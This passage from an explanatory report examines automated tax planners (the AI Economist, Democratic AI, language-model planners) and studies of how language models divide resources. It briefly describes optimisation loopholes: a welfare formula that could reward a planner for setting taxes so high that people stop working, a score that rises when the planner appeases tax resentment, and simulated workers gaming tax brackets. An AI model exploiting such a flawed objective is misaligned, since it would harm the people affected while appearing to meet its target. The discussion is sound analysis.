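Relational egalitarians can object to great wealth even if nobody is short of money, because a fortune large enough to buy newspapers or influence elections can threaten other people's standing. They have less reason to object to inequality between people who never interact. Parfit imagined a world divided into two populations, unaware of each other, with one at 100 and the other at 200. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself may prefer a world where both are at 140. A relational egalitarian has no reason to, since neither population can dominate or look down on the other. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that we can't settle how far egalitarian principles reach until we know in what ways inequality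 is bad. The answer affects whether an AI adviser should consider only inequality among a country's residents.

Relational equality requires little information about people's past choices, which protects their privacy, but an AI adviser can't tell from a wellbeing table whether a policy achieves it. Two benefit systems may produce the same incomes while one makes claimants plead with an official every month. The adviser would have to examine the rules, including what claimants must disclose and how they can appeal. This can reveal that a policy is humiliating even if it scores well on every formula, but it rarely helps to choose between two income tax schedules that are administered with the same courtesy to everyone.

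## Writing a principle into an automated tax planner

Most of the rules so far fit into one line of code. Once a programmer has written that line, a computer can try a huge number of tax schedules and keep the one that scores best. Researchers at the software company Salesforce built the best-known planner of this kind. Zheng, Trott and colleagues described the first version in *The AI Economist* (2020) and developed it further in a second paper with the same short title (2021), which became a journal article in 2022. They say their results are not ready for use in real policy.

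### Workers, houses and taxes

Four simulated workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses, which earn them coins. The workers differ in skill. In the first version, the least skilled earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled earns 22.2. Each worker's wellbeing, called utility here, rises with coins and falls with effort:

utility = (coins^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) − labour

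As before, η sets how fast the value of extra money falls. Each run of the simulation lasts ten tax years. The planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets and shares the revenue equally among the workers. Its inputs include what the workers earn and own, but not how skilled they are.

The workers and the planner start with no knowledge of economics and learn through reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error in which a program does more of whatever raised its score. Each worker's score is its own utility, and the planner's score is calculated from a formula for social welfare. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, training both together is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other faces. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes under a cap that rose gradually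 from 10% to 100%. The low-skilled workers learned to stop building and instead sell wood and stone to the high-skilled ones, although nobody had programmed them to specialise.

### What "equality times productivity" rewards

The planner's main objective multiplies total coins by a measure of equality. That measure is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, rescaled so that it reaches 0 when one person has everything:

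Score = total coins × (1 − Gini × n/(n−1))

It looks like a neutral compromise between two things that most people want. But with four workers, the formula is exactly equivalent to this one:

Score = 2 × the poorest worker's coins + 1⅓ × the second poorest's + ⅔ × the third's + 0 × the richest's

The richest worker's coins therefore add nothing to the score. If four workers have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, the score is 66.7. If the richest worker's 40 coins become 140, total output doubles but the score stays the same. In larger populations, the weights fall evenly from 2 for the poorest person to 0 for the richest. Extra earnings by the richest worker can still raise the score, but only because the planner can tax them and give the money to the others.

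That is a substantial ethical position that a utilitarian would reject. Applied to the wellbeing scores in the table of five options, the formula ranks Targeted highest, with 163 points, ahead of Worst-off first, with 156. Growth, the utilitarian choice, comes fourth with 120. Researchers repeatedly use multiplicative formulas like this one, and one benchmark for language models multiplies fairness by efficiency.

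The formula also counts coins instead of wellbeing. The workers dislike effort, but their effort doesn't enter the planner's score. If a tax schedule led everyone to work twice as hard for 10% more coins, the score would rise by 10%, even if every worker was worse off.

The second objective does use utility. It averages the workers' utilities, giving twice the weight to a worker with half as many coins. Zheng and colleagues call this "utilitarian", but a utilitarian would weight everyone's utility equally. In the 2021 version η is 0.23, so an extra coin adds only 17% more utility for a worker with half as many coins as another. Once the weights are included and held fixed, that coin counts 2.3 times as much, so most of the priority for the poor comes from the weights.

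### Results against other tax systems

The researchers compared their planner with no taxes, with a version of the US federal schedule, and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Saez's formula gives the best marginal tax rate at each level of income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

The distributive principle enters through G, the weight that society puts on an extra dollar for people above that income, where the average weight for the whole population is 1. The term a reflects how many people earn about that much compared with how many earn more, and e measures how strongly people's earnings respond to taxes.

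In the 2020 paper, the AI planner's taxes produced 47% more equality and 11% less output than having no taxes. The planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula on equality multiplied by productivity. This comparison favours the planner, because the researchers trained it to maximise that product but chose the Saez formula's weights for a related, different goal.

The 2021 comparison was fairer because the researchers tuned the Saez formula separately for each objective. With four workers, the AI planner scored about 12% higher than the formula on the product and 8% higher on the weighted average. With ten workers, the margins were 8.6% and 2%.

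Tuning the formula also showed why it didn't perform better. A standard statistical estimate from the simulated data put e at about 0.87, but the Saez schedule worked best when the researchers assumed an e of about 3. If G is 0.25 and a is 1.5, that change cuts the recommended tax rate from 36% to 14%. Part of the mismatch is because the formula assumes that one worker's response to taxes doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder led it to buy less wood and stone. The two least skilled workers then earned less, although they were far too poor to pay that tax.

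The best schedule also depended on the objective. Both objectives led to similar taxes with four workers, but with ten the schedules diverged, and overall tax rates were lower when the planner maximised the product. Of the two older systems, the Saez taxes always beat the US schedule on the weighted average but often lost to it on the product. If an adviser reported only that simulations favoured one of these systems, the user could not tell that the result depended on the choice of objective.

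Writing down the objective did not make the resulting policy easy to explain. In the four-worker economy of the 2021 paper, the planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest rates on the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues say that no intuitive explanation is possible. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), who include one of the planner's designers, describe the original plan in their review *Deep mechanism design* as having marginal rates above 50% at every income and up to 80% on lower incomes, and they doubt that voters would accept it. High rates on low incomes needn't make the poor worse off when everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. The less skilled workers did receive more than they paid, but a real government spends most of its revenue on things other than equal payments.

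The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax. High earners alternated between good and bad years, which moved more of their income into brackets with low rates. The researchers did not see this under the US schedule, where rates only rise with income.

### A planner trained on votes

A planner could also learn a rule from what people vote for. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried this at the AI company DeepMind in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, using an investment game for four players. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts of at most 10. Players decide how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before a redistribution rule divides it among them.

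Suppose that the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the three poorer players each put in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins. The three standard rules that the researchers tested would divide it like this:

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | By coins put in | 8.0 | 6.4 |
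| Liberal egalitarian | By share of own coins put in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. Equal division rewards people who put in nothing, and contributions under it fell over the rounds. The libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player in this example puts in 5 coins and gets back 3.9. In the experiments, richer players contributed less under this rule when the others had less.

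The researchers used about 4,000 pilot records to train neural networks to imitate human players. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. The winning rule was close to liberal egalitarian but returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. It resembles Roemer's method of judging effort against circumstances, with a penalty for too little effort.

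New groups of people then played under both the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted on which to use again. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against strict egalitarian division, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, its share against the liberal egalitarian rule was 47.4%, statistically a tie. It also won 62.4% of votes against human referees, who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won.

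Koster and colleagues argue that this approach spares AI researchers from having to choose an objective. It spares them from choosing between equality and output, but they still chose majority rule and the voters, who were online workers in Britain and the United States. Whenever the players started unequal, three poorer players could outvote one richer player. The simulated players also voted according to their payouts divided by their starting coins, because this had best predicted real votes. One more coin therefore swayed a player who started with 2 coins five times as much as one who started with 10. This was in effect a distributional weight, derived from voters' behaviour instead of a programmer's formula.

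Majorities can also abuse this power. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated a society of three workers who elected one of themselves to set taxes. Two of them kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility.

### Language models as planners

A language model can do the planner's job without further training. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tests GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash in three simple games. Each model reads a description of the economy and a list of the policies tried so far, with their scores, and then proposes the next policy. In one game, seven players pick apples that grow back only if enough are left, and the planner taxes players according to how fast they pick.

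GPT-4o mini scored about as well there as the AI Economist's method, and settled on a policy after about 36,000 steps of play, compared with 984,000. The AI Economist's method scored higher in another game, where players had to clean a river before apples would grow. The language models tended to avoid extreme incentives, even when a large payment for cleaning would have worked best.

Both models did worse when the researchers removed the description and asked only for numbers that would maximise an unnamed function, apparently because the models had been relying on prior knowledge of such problems. That knowledge makes them efficient, but it also means that the written objective is only one influence on the policy. The policy could also reflect a language model's own assumptions about what taxes are reasonable.

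Gasztowtt and colleagues also found that the AI Economist's planner performed just as well when they replaced everything it could observe with fixed numbers. A single unchanging tax schedule, which anyone could have read, would have been enough.

Karten and colleagues built a more detailed tax simulation in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, played both the planner and 100 workers with incomes and backgrounds based on US census data. The planner's schedule raised their measure of social welfare by 93% over the US federal rates, while a Saez schedule tuned by trial and error raised it by 114%. By contrast, *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner outperformed the Saez system. The two results come from different simulations, and the comparison depends heavily on how carefully the researchers tune the Saez rates. Karten and colleagues started their tuning from their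 own planner's solution.

To measure welfare, a language model judges whether each worker would be satisfied with the taxes. If not, the program subtracts a penalty large enough to halve the worker's utility. One of the workers is an entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. The formula counts that political opinion as a loss of wellbeing, so a planner can raise its score by giving way to people who resent taxes.

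The other problem is in the formula, which divides each worker's utility by their income before tax and adds up the results:

Score = u₁/z₁ + u₂/z₂ + … + uₙ/zₙ

Dividing each worker's utility by her income before tax is meant to give poorer workers more weight. But suppose a worker's income rises from 50 to 100 and her utility from 100 to 150. She is better off, yet her part of the score falls from 2 to 1.5. If she almost stopped working and lived on her share of the tax revenue, her income before tax would be close to zero and her part of the score could become very large. Taken literally, the formula can reward a planner for setting taxes so high that people all but stop working.

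Karten and colleagues report that total work held up, so their planner does not seem to have exploited this loophole. But the models in these experiments are far weaker than those of late 2026. A better planner would be more likely to find the loophole, so a mistake in the objective does more harm as optimisation improves.

### Simulated people and real ones

Even with a sound objective, the planner learns from simulated people, who may react differently from real ones. Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2020 by paying American online workers to play the house-building game in groups of four. They removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, and they cut the income brackets to a third of their size because people built less than the AI workers did. The AI planner's taxes did about as well as the Saez taxes on equality times productivity, and better than all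 the other systems on the weighted average. But people also did things the AI workers had not, such as blocking other players' access to wood and stone or trapping them in corners.

Koster and colleagues measured the effect such differences can have by training a second planner on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this planner paid out mainly to the three poorer ones. Real players with more money soon stopped contributing, which left everybody worse off, including the poorer players. Overall, 57.2% of participants preferred the planner trained on imitations of real people.

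Simulating people with language models doesn't solve the problem. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 language-model agents in a simulated town based on part of Pokhara, Nepal. When the researchers gave 20 of the agents 5,000 rupees each, those agents spent only 3% to 4% of the money over 13 simulated days. Real households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, though estimates for them usually cover months, which may explain part of the gap. When tourists arrived at twelve times the rate, business revenue was more than four times as high, but wages were almost unchanged.

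A planner that learned from this town would predict that cash grants do little for local shops and that a tourism boom does little for workers. Its predictions might differ if another language model simulated the residents, since swapping the model changed every outcome Regmi and colleagues measured.

Tacchetti and colleagues point out that a planner needs an accurate model of how people would react to a new policy, but data from real people come from those living under the old one. One team dealt with this in the investment game by repeatedly training a new rule, trying it on new players and updating the simulation. After about seven rounds, its rule beat strong rules designed by people. This is practical for a half-hour game, but a finance ministry can't test seven tax systems on a country.

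## How language models divide resources in controlled tests

When nobody gives a language model an objective, researchers can find its default distributive principle only by observing what it does. Using a method from experimental economics, they give a model something to divide, repeat the question many times, and compare the answers with fixed rules or with people's choices. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 reach conclusions that seem incompatible. In one, most models count as utilitarian. In another, most are more averse to inequality than people are, and in a third, most reject shares that people would accept. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers asked the models to do different things.

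### Handing out work

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has 20 language models each run a small labour market. The model receives a series of questions in mathematics or factual research and assigns each one to one of twelve workers, which are smaller language models of very different ability. If a worker fails, the model can reassign the question, up to a limit. Within each of the 63 series, the same workers tend to do best, so spreading the work evenly means giving more of it to weak workers.

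Fairness here is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each worker receives. Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which rises with the length of the answers. The overall score is fairness times efficiency, much like the AI Economist's main objective.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest-scoring model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
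| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient model) | 0.45 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Grok-4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: pick a worker at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule: pick the worker with the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: pick from the most efficient workers | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a "strong default utilitarian orientation", but the table doesn't support that very well. Picking workers at random scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. A model that maximized only output should have come close to 122 on efficiency, but the highest score among the models was 69.5. Grok-4 did worse than the fewest-tasks rule on both fairness and efficiency, so no way of weighing the two could justify its choices. The other models got more output than that rule but gave up a lot of equality for a modest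 gain.

This looks at least as much like poor play as like a distributive principle. Each worker started with a public rating of its general ability, and Shi and colleagues found that the leading chat models kept relying on those ratings even when a worker's results were mediocre. To keep the prompts short, the researchers also showed the models only the three most recent turns. But one simple rule, choosing among the six most efficient workers, scored 17.0, below all 20 models.

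The benchmark also never measures wellbeing, so the utilitarian label would still be a problem even if the models performed better. Shi and colleagues treat each task as a job opportunity and measure a worker's welfare by the number of tasks it receives. Total welfare is therefore the number of assignments, which is the same however the model distributes them, except that failures create extra assignments. A utilitarian would have no reason to prefer an uneven allocation. The models were pursuing correct answers at low cost, with limited success.

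Small changes to the prompt changed the results. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Threatening penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average across ten models and lowered efficiency by 6.3 points. The same threat raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness from 0.49 to 0.72. Presenting fairness as valuable for its own sake raised average fairness by only 0.02.

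### Dividing objects that people value differently

Two other studies gave models a list of objects and the value that each person placed on each one. Suppose that Mia values a lamp at 45, a rug at 20 and a clock at 35, while Leo values them at 35, 40 and 25. The numbers come from an example in Hosseini and Khanna (2025), *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, and four of the possible divisions are:

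| Mia gets | Leo gets | Value to Mia | Value to Leo | What is special about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Lamp | 35 | 35 | Perfectly equal |
| Lamp | Rug | 45 | 40 | Envy-free |
| Lamp | Rug and clock | 45 | 65 | Best for the worse-off person |
| Lamp and clock | Rug | 80 | 40 | Highest total |

A division is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own. In the second row, Mia prefers her lamp to Leo's rug, and Leo prefers his rug to her lamp. Nobody gets the clock, because the other person would envy whoever received it. Envy-freeness is an egalitarian idea about shares rather than wellbeing. Testing for it doesn't require comparing Mia's 45 with Leo's 40, whereas a utilitarian or maximin adviser has to make such comparisons between people.

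Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten resource-division problems that the economists Herreiner and Puppe had put to people in 2007. They asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. In one problem, 32.6% of people chose the perfectly equal division, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other three models never did. Across all ten problems, the models favoured divisions that were efficient or envy-free.

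The models may not have been wrong. In nine of the ten problems the most equal division was wasteful, because another division would have made at least one person better off and no one worse off. Mia and Leo's equal division is wasteful too, since both would do better with the lamp and the rug. People who choose equality in such cases are levelling down, and even an adviser who doesn't favour inequality might refuse to do that.

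The tenth problem is more telling. Three people share three objects and 5 units of money. One allocation of the objects gives them values of 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45. This division is equal and wastes nothing, and 55.1% of people found it. GPT-4o found it in 8% of attempts and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never found it.

The results changed when the researchers gave the models four or five divisions to choose from. GPT-4o now chose the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time on every problem tested, and Claude chose it more than 70% of the time on all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it, and Gemini usually picked the division with the highest total.

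GPT-4o and Claude seem to have preferred equal divisions all along but been unable to find them. Their explanations described handing out objects one at a time to people who valued them highly, which tends to produce a high total value or an envy-free division but rarely an equal one. Even when the researchers told GPT-4o that it cared about minimising inequality, it succeeded only about 17% of the time. Gemini and Llama preferred efficient divisions in both formats, which makes it more plausible that this preference is real.

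The models' choices from the menu would be worrying in an economic adviser. In two of the problems, the equal division had no merit besides equality, and the menu included divisions that were envy-free, better for the worst-off person or more efficient. GPT-4o and Claude still chose the equal division more than 80% of the time. An adviser with the same habit would favour Equal in the table of five policies, despite the levelling down.

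Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested three of the same models on tens of thousands of randomly generated problems, typically with five people and 15 objects. They told each model to divide the objects "fairly" but did not define the word. The models had to return only the division, with no written reasoning.

Complete envy-freeness is often impossible when nobody can cut the objects up, so the researchers used a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good. It allows envy that would disappear if one object were removed from the other person's bundle. They measured how close each division came to this standard and to the highest possible total value:

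| Method | Closeness to envy-freeness up to one good | Share of the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 100% | 86% |

The 35% for GPT-4o means that, on average, the most envious person valued their own bundle at about a third of what they thought someone else's was worth, even with one object removed from the other bundle. Maximum Nash welfare, a standard algorithm, picks the division with the highest product of everyone's values. Maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, so this is the prioritarian formula with a γ of 1. When told to be fair, the models ended up closer to the utilitarian sum, which gained six to eight percentage points of total value but produced much more envy.

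Whether this makes them utilitarian depends on what the values mean. In the random problems, some people put higher numbers on everything, and with 15 objects one person's values might add up to 450 and another's to 1,050. If two people share four identical chairs, and one values each chair at 60 and the other at 30, giving all four to the first person produces the highest total. That is the utilitarian answer if the numbers measure wellbeing, but it is a mistake if the first person just uses bigger numbers, or is richer and would pay more. The Nash method gives each person two chairs either way, because doubling all of one person's numbers doesn't change which division has the highest product of the two people's totals.

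The models became much less fair by the researchers' standard as the gap between people's totals grew. They did better on real cases from Spliddit, a website for dividing goods, where every user has exactly 1,000 points to spread over the objects. They were also more even-handed when there were as many objects as people, and tended to give each person one, even if that lowered the total value. It made little difference whether the objects were heirlooms for siblings or machines for teams.

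The choice of test problems can change the main conclusion. In an earlier version of the study, *Don’t Try This at Home*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah drew each value independently from 0 to 10, which creates less conflict between fairness and total value. The models struck what the researchers called a good trade-off between the two in small problems, and the researchers mainly concluded that the models were not yet competent enough to divide things in the real world.

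### Splitting a sum of money

In the dictator game, one player receives a pot of money and decides how much of it to give another, who has no power to bargain. A selfish player gives nothing. To describe players who do share, economists often use a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999:

value of a split = my share − envy × (the other player's lead over me) − guilt × (my lead over the other player)

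The formula treats the lead of a player who is behind as zero. *LLM economicus?*, a 2024 paper that fitted the formula to older models, also calls the two parameters envy and guilt. A player who is ahead loses a dollar by passing it to the other player but reduces the lead by two, so they will share if their guilt parameter is above 0.5. With a pot of $100 and a guilt of 0.4, keeping everything is worth 100 − (0.4 × 100), or 60, which is more than the 50 from an equal split. With a guilt of 0.6, keeping everything is worth 40, which is less than an equal split.

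Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, played this game with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most offered close to half, and their estimated guilt parameters, converted from the logarithms in the paper, run from about 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2. The two exceptions were Gemma 3, which always offered nothing in the basic game, and Llama 4 Maverick, which usually offered very little and had an estimated guilt parameter of about 0.17. The paper cites a review of human experiments that puts people between 0.4 and 0.5 on both parameters.

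The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Taken literally, a guilt parameter of 1.5 means a player would rather throw a dollar away than stay a dollar further ahead, and nobody tested whether the models would do that. The offers also don't determine the exact figure, because in the formula Cook and colleagues used, a smaller guilt parameter combined with less envy and less random variation predicts the same offers.

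An equal split also doesn't show which distributive principle a player follows, because the pot is fixed and the players are interchangeable. Prioritarians, followers of maximin and people who dislike inequality for its own sake would all divide the money equally. Utilitarians would too, as long as extra money adds less wellbeing to someone who has more. The game can separate selfish players from these groups, but the interesting disagreements for an economic adviser are between the groups themselves.

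Some models' answers changed greatly with the role the prompt assigned. When the researchers asked the models to advise the player holding the money, both Llama 4 models and both Mistral Small models suggested giving away about 6% or less. When asked to be that player, Llama 4 Scout offered about 45%. Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 29% or 51%, depending on whether the prompt described the game in the first or the third person. OLMo 2 and the basic version of Phi 4 stayed near half in both roles.

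Advising one player to keep the money is not very strange, because that player is the client. But a system that advises a ministry is supposed to serve everyone the policy affects, and neither version of the game tests a model in that role.

Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader with a $100,000 position can offer a buyer a discount, and loses nothing if the buyer refuses. The payoffs have the same structure as in the dictator game, but both Llama 4 models now gave away nothing, and other models also gave less. The researchers read this as a sign that the models' fairness is fragile. That may be right, though most people would also see no reason to give an institutional buyer a discount. The models might be applying the same principle in both cases but not treating the buyer as someone with a claim to a share.

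Telling the models to answer as one of 60 fictional people had much less effect. Differences between these characters explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but under 6% for the other models tested. A more direct method was to alter the models' internal calculations, using the difference between how the models processed prompts about a "fair" agent and a "rationally optimizing" one. This moved offers towards either half or nothing, and at extreme settings even Gemma 3 began to share.

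Some models recognised the experiment. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by citing game theory research on which offers people commonly accept, although it would have kept the whole pot if the other player had refused. In the ultimatum game, unlike the dictator game, a refusal leaves both players with nothing. An answer like Phi 4's may reflect training text about ultimatum games more than any view about sharing.

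*How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) varied the stakes in the ultimatum game and whether the opponent was a person or another AI. Some models behaved selfishly, some shared much as people do, and others gave away considerably more than half. The models' reasoning showed that these largest offers reflected the risk that the other player would refuse, although the offers alone would have looked altruistic.

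*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did in the dictator game. As receivers in the ultimatum game, all the models except DeepSeek would accept less than people would, and GPT accepted as little as $1 in all 100 runs. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, this pattern looks like strong guilt and very little envy, so a single measure of "inequality aversion" would be misleading.

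### Judging one's own share

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge someone else's division of resources. The model plays one of four pirates who have found ten objects, each worth between $1 and $50 to it. It is told what it has received and asked whether its share is acceptable, or whether it would like to swap with another pirate. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the model and its own share is worth $73, which is more than a quarter.

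The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 150 people who had answered the same questions in the same order. Depending on the model, the answers agreed between 55% and 67% of the time. Phi-4-14B, a small model, came closest to people, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest one tested, agreed with them 61% of the time. A coin toss would agree half the time on the yes-or-no questions. People also disagreed with each other, so no model that gives one answer to each question could have scored 100%. Agreement between models and people was highest for very large and very small shares, where people also agreed most with each other.

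Most models accepted divisions less often than people did. People accepted 80% of divisions when the prompt described only the pirate's own share and 86% when it described everyone's shares, compared with 33% and 19% for GPT-5.6-Terra. The models nearly always accepted envy-free divisions, but the most advanced ones hardly ever accepted divisions that met only a weaker standard, such as envy-freeness up to one good. DeepSeek-70B was an exception, with acceptance rates of 77% and 73%.

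*Outraged AI* (2025) found a similarly sharp threshold in an experiment where models could pay to punish an unequal split. The models punished much more as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, and their punishment stayed high for more unequal splits. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models were less sensitive to the cost than people were.

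Models that would count as egalitarian based on their rejections look self-interested in their choices about swaps. When a swap would have made both pirates better off, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. But most models never accepted a swap that helped the other pirate at their own expense, which a substantial fraction of people did.

The standard the models applied seems to have depended on the question they were asked. Han and colleagues used another language model to classify the written reasoning of three of the models. When told only about their own bundle and asked if it was acceptable, the models mostly checked whether it held at least a quarter of the total value. When asked about swapping, they mostly considered what they would gain, unless the division was already envy-free. Even replacing "acceptable" with "fair" lowered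 the acceptance rate.

A high standard also has drawbacks. When the objects can't be divided exactly, someone has to accept an imperfect share, and a model negotiating for a person might reject a deal that the person would have accepted. Han and colleagues tried to bring two small models closer to human answers by training them on the survey responses. One learned to give the most common answer without distinguishing fair divisions from unfair ones, and the other got much worse on the swap questions. The survey covered mostly people in the United States and Canada, and none of its scenarios gave anyone a greater need for the treasure or a better claim to it, though need and claim both change how models allocate medical care and public money.

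### Why the findings conflict

The five studies differ in ways that would change the answers even if a model had one fixed principle.

| Study | Model's role | What is at stake | Does equality lower the total? | What models tended to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Outside allocator | Work | Yes | Spread work unevenly, for little extra output |
| Hosseini and Khanna | Mostly outside allocator | Objects, sometimes money | Usually | Propose efficient or envy-free divisions |
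| Cookson and colleagues | Outside allocator | Objects | Usually | Favour a high total |
| Cook and colleagues | Player, or adviser to one | Money | No | Split equally as players |
| Han and colleagues | Recipient | A share of objects | Not relevant to the question | Reject shares that people accept |

Language models may be consistent when they favour a high total but split money equally. A utilitarian gives a violin to the person who would enjoy it most and divides $100 equally between two strangers, because equality lowers total wellbeing only in the first case. The models could be doing the same. To tell a utilitarian from an egalitarian, a test has to use cases where equality lowers total wellbeing, and measure that loss. Shi and colleagues measured output instead, and Cookson and colleagues measured reported values that may not be comparable between people.

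A model's role matters because a model that plays for itself can show selfishness, guilt or envy, while an outside allocator has no stake in the outcome. Hosseini and Khanna gave models the same problem in both roles and found no consistent pattern. Some models favoured themselves when they had a stake, and others gave up part of what they could have had. An economic adviser is most like the outside allocator, so the dictator game and the pirate game are the least relevant tests, even though they include some of the more striking comparisons with people.

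Wording can change which standard a model applies. Cookson and colleagues got fairer divisions from all three models by defining envy-freeness up to one good in the prompt, but the models still tended to favour a high total value when people valued the goods very differently. When the researchers removed every mention of fairness and presented the same condition as a pure mathematics problem, GPT-4o and Gemini lost this tendency, but Claude did not. The word "fair" apparently led the models to apply their own ideas of fairness. A government that wants an AI adviser to follow a particular principle would therefore do better to give it the formula than to ask it to be fair.

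Some of the results reflect the models' limited ability, and these are probably the most outdated. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and their developers have replaced them several times since. A current model should easily work out that 5 units of money will bring everyone to 45, so the options GPT-4o and Claude chose from a menu are probably a better guide to their successors than the ones they proposed unaided. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did badly at assigning work, are also out of date. Cook and colleagues deliberately used downloadable models, most of them small, which never represented the systems that most people consult. Newer models have also overtaken GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in any of the five studies.

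Newer models show no sign of simply becoming more like people. In the pirate study, the advanced reasoning models were stricter than most of the smaller ones. The amount of reasoning a test allows may matter as much as the model's age. Shi and colleagues found that shorter reasoning led to less equal allocations. Cookson and colleagues allowed no written reasoning, so the preference for high totals in their test might have been weaker if the models had been able to work through each problem first.

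A cleaner test would give a model the table of five policies, state that the numbers measure wellbeing, and ask it to advise a government in which it has no stake. Choosing Growth would point to the utilitarian sum, Targeted to moderate priority for the worse off, Threshold to the headcount rule, and Worst-off first to maximin. The researcher would need to shuffle the rows and change the wording to see whether the model still makes the same choice.

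A model that consistently chooses Targeted from a table might still follow a different principle when drafting a budget. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 15 standard tests of preferences, including how much they cared about other people's payoffs and about inequality. The models then played three games in which their own payoff could conflict with the group's or with the environment. Preferences from the standard tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, but preferences estimated from one game helped to predict behaviour in the others. Testing a model on budgets would therefore be a more reliable way to find out which principle it follows when drafting them.

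## How language models weigh need, blame and benefit

The people a government divides money between usually differ. One may be worse off than another, may have caused their own hardship, or may gain more from the same help. Need matters especially to prioritarians, blame to luck egalitarians and benefit to utilitarians. Three studies from July and August 2026 tested how language models treat claimants who differ in some of these ways, and the results seem to conflict. In one study, models gave less money to people who had caused their own hardship. In another, models did not let a patient's past behaviour decide who got a kidney.

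### Five explanations for the same unpaid rent

Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, tested 14 models on 600 requests for financial help. The requests resemble appeals on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, and Lukk wrote them by hand after analysing about 1.3 million real campaigns. They cover 15 situations involving medical care, rent or education. Each situation comes with five different explanations of the hardship, under names that suggest eight combinations of race and gender. In one of the rent cases, the claimant has no working car and has lost most of their shifts:

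| Type of explanation | What the claimant says happened |
|---|---|
| No cause | Gives no reason for being without transport |
| Structural | Had a car accident |
| Self-caused | Put off having engine trouble checked until the car broke down |
| Stigmatised | Committed a drink-driving offence and had an accident |
| Stigmatised, with redemption | The same, but takes responsibility and has started counselling |

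All five are two months behind on the rent and afraid of eviction. In the rating task, a model sees one request and gives it a priority from 1 to 5. In the ranking task, it puts several requests in order, and in the allocating task, it divides $10,000 among them. In all three tasks, the model returns only numbers.

When the models divided the money among claimants with the five explanations, an equal share would have been $2,000. Claimants whose problem had a structural cause received $469 more on average than those who had caused their own problem, who received $691 more than stigmatised claimants. Stigmatised claimants who had begun to make amends received $795 more than those who hadn't. Grok 4.20 raised that last average by giving them $3,508 more, while the other 13 models averaged about $590. In the ranking task, each of these differences between claimants moved a request by more than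 one place out of five.

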